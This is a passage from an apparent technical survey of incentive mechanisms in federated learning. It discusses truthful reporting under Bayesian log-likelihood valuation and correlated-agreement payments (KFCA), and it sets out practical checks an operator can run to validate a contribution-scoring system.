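Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, reach a stronger result for a different setting. Their participants hand datasets to a trusted mediator, who trains a Bayesian model, which represents its uncertainty about the parameters as probabilities. The utility of a coalition's data $D_C$ is the amount by which they raise the log probability of a validation set $T$ that no participant has seen:

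$$v(D_C) = \log p(T \mid D_C) - \log p(T).$$

Scoring by log probability rewards honest beliefs. Suppose a participant's data imply that a patient has a 70% chance of having a disease. If the model reports 70%, the participant expects a log probability of $0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 = -0.61$. If altered data make the model report 90%, the participant expects $0.7 \ln 0.9 + 0.3 \ln 0.1 = -0.76$, which is worse. Scoring by accuracy would not discourage the change, because the model predicts the disease in both cases.

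A participant can't influence the utility of coalitions that leave it out, and it expects honest data to give the highest utility in those that include it. Honest reporting therefore maximises its expected Shapley value if the other participants are honest too. The same is true of other semivalues, including the Banzhaf value.

The proof makes demanding assumptions. Everyone must agree on the model, the validation set must follow that model, each participant must believe the others' data are genuine, and each can submit only one dataset. Sim and colleagues leave non-Bayesian models, including ordinary neural networks, to future work. Keeping the validation set hidden also rules out scores that clients calculate themselves, such as those designed for secure aggregation.

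### Payment by agreement between clients

If nobody can supply a validation set, a server could pay clients only for agreeing with each other beyond what chance would produce. This method, called correlated agreement, comes from research on crowdsourcing. Paying for all agreement would reward two clients who always answer "yes", because they agree every time.

Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, propose a simpler version called KFCA. Clients report on many small tasks, such as classifying a shared set of images that need no correct labels. If there is no such set, each parameter of the model becomes a task, and the report is whether the client's update raises or lowers it. For each task it pays for, the server takes these steps:

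1. It picks another client and adds 1 if the two reports on that task match.
2. It picks a different task for each of the two clients and subtracts 1 if those reports match.

Suppose the tasks are yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Honest clients are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The table shows the average payment for a client paired with an honest one.

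| Client's reports | Matches on the same task | Matches on different tasks | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always reversed | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |

The proof uses a table $\Delta$ of excess agreement. For answers $a$ and $b$, $\Delta(a,b)$ is the probability that one client observes $a$ and the other $b$ on the same task, minus the probability expected by chance. Witt and colleagues assume that $\Delta$ is positive when the answers are the same and negative when they differ. Under honest reporting, clients are credited with all the positive entries and none of the negative ones. If a client merges or swaps answers while the others stay honest, it loses positive entries or gains negative ones.

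There is one exception. If every client called cats "dogs" and dogs "cats", they would all earn as much as honest clients. No method that only compares reports can detect this. Witt and colleagues therefore also assume that most clients are honest. If a share $\lambda$ of the clients reverse their answers and honest clients have an error rate of $\alpha$, an honest client's expected payment on yes-or-no questions is

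$$(1 - 2\lambda)\left[\tfrac12 - 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\right],$$

which is positive whenever $\lambda$ is below one half and $\alpha$ is too. This formula assumes equally common answers and equally likely errors in both directions. With more than two answers, the share of dishonest clients that the method can tolerate depends on which answers clients tend to confuse.

The most doubtful assumption is that clients' errors are independent. Witt and colleagues justify it on the grounds that clients do not communicate during a round, but all clients start from the same shared model and may repeat its mistakes. Suppose the shared model misclassifies 10% of the images, most clients repeat those errors, and one specialist hospital corrects them. The specialist's reports will match the others' on only 90% of the images, so it could earn less than clients with worse models.

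The payments also do not measure marginal contribution. In the five-client example, A and B would be paid for agreeing with each other, although the group would lose nothing if either one left. C would probably earn less because its data is unusual. In the extreme case, where two clients each have data from only one class and the classes differ, each client always predicts its own class and both earn nothing. Witt and colleagues regard this as correct because such clients cannot check each other's work.

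They tested the assumption about $\Delta$ on handwritten digits with five clients, whose data ranged from nearly IID to very different. It held for all 50 pairs of clients. When the clients' data differed most, an honest client earned 0.039 on average and a dishonest one −0.039. On news articles, they report that the assumption held for Dirichlet parameters of 0.5 and above, but they don't report the result for 0.1. This check also can't show whether clients are right. The paper states that, when there are two possible answers, the condition holds exactly when both clients are right more than half of the time, but it also holds when both are wrong more than half of the time.

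In another test, five clients trained a model on 672 images to detect missing components on circuit boards, and the client with poor data scored lower than the rest. For language models, the researchers fine-tuned small add-on modules for general text, finance, medicine and code. Honest clients scored between 0.21 and 0.45, clients that sent random or empty updates scored about zero, and clients that reversed their updates scored between −0.37 and −0.46. The clients had IID data in equal amounts, so these tests did not cover the hardest case.

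In theory, a client that reports honestly on 75% of the parameters and randomly on the rest should be paid 75% as much as a fully honest client, but the paper reports about 50%. Either the test worked differently from its description or some other effect reduced the payments.

KFCA seems best suited to checking that clients did their training when nobody has labelled data, and less suited to dividing the value of a model.

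### Checks on a scoring system

An operator can test a scoring system before any money depends on it, by changing one thing at a time and adding clients whose correct scores are known.

| Check | Expected result for the Shapley value | Likely cause of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same saved updates twice | Identical scores | Sampling error |
| Train again with a new random seed | Similar scores | Training randomness |
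| Add a client with zero weight in the average | A score of zero and no payment | A software error, or a payment rule that shifts the zero point |
| Enter one client's data twice | Equal scores for the two copies | Noise, or copies that took part in different rounds |
| Add clients with more and more wrong labels | Scores fall as errors increase | A coarse utility function, or an approximation that discards small differences |
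| Add an honest client with one rare class | No accusation | A detection rule that penalizes unusual data |

The planted null client should have zero weight in the average, because an empty update with positive weight can get a negative score. The payment check is also useful because a rule that subtracts the lowest score from every score will pay the null client whenever another client's score is negative.

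Planted duplicates lower the scores of real clients who hold the same data, so the operator should use them only in trial runs. Leave-one-out can pass the duplicate check by giving both copies a score of zero, so equal scores alone would not show that it can measure the value of the copied data.

Repeating the calculation with different seeds shows how precise the payments can be. If a client's share has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, its payment from a $10,000 pool will typically be off by about $300 when based on a single run. Averaging nine runs reduces this error to about $100. If two clients' average scores differ by less than the remaining error, the consortium could pay them the same amount. It should also repeat the calculation under another aggregation rule, because running more seeds does not measure how much the scores depend on the rule.

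An operator can plant honest clients to help set the threshold for flagging real ones. Suppose the operator adds a typical honest client to 19 trial runs and flags a real client only if it scores below all 19 of the planted client's scores. A real client of the same quality would have a 5% chance of being flagged. With ten such clients, the chance of flagging at least one would be about one in three, so the operator should investigate a flagged client before excluding it.
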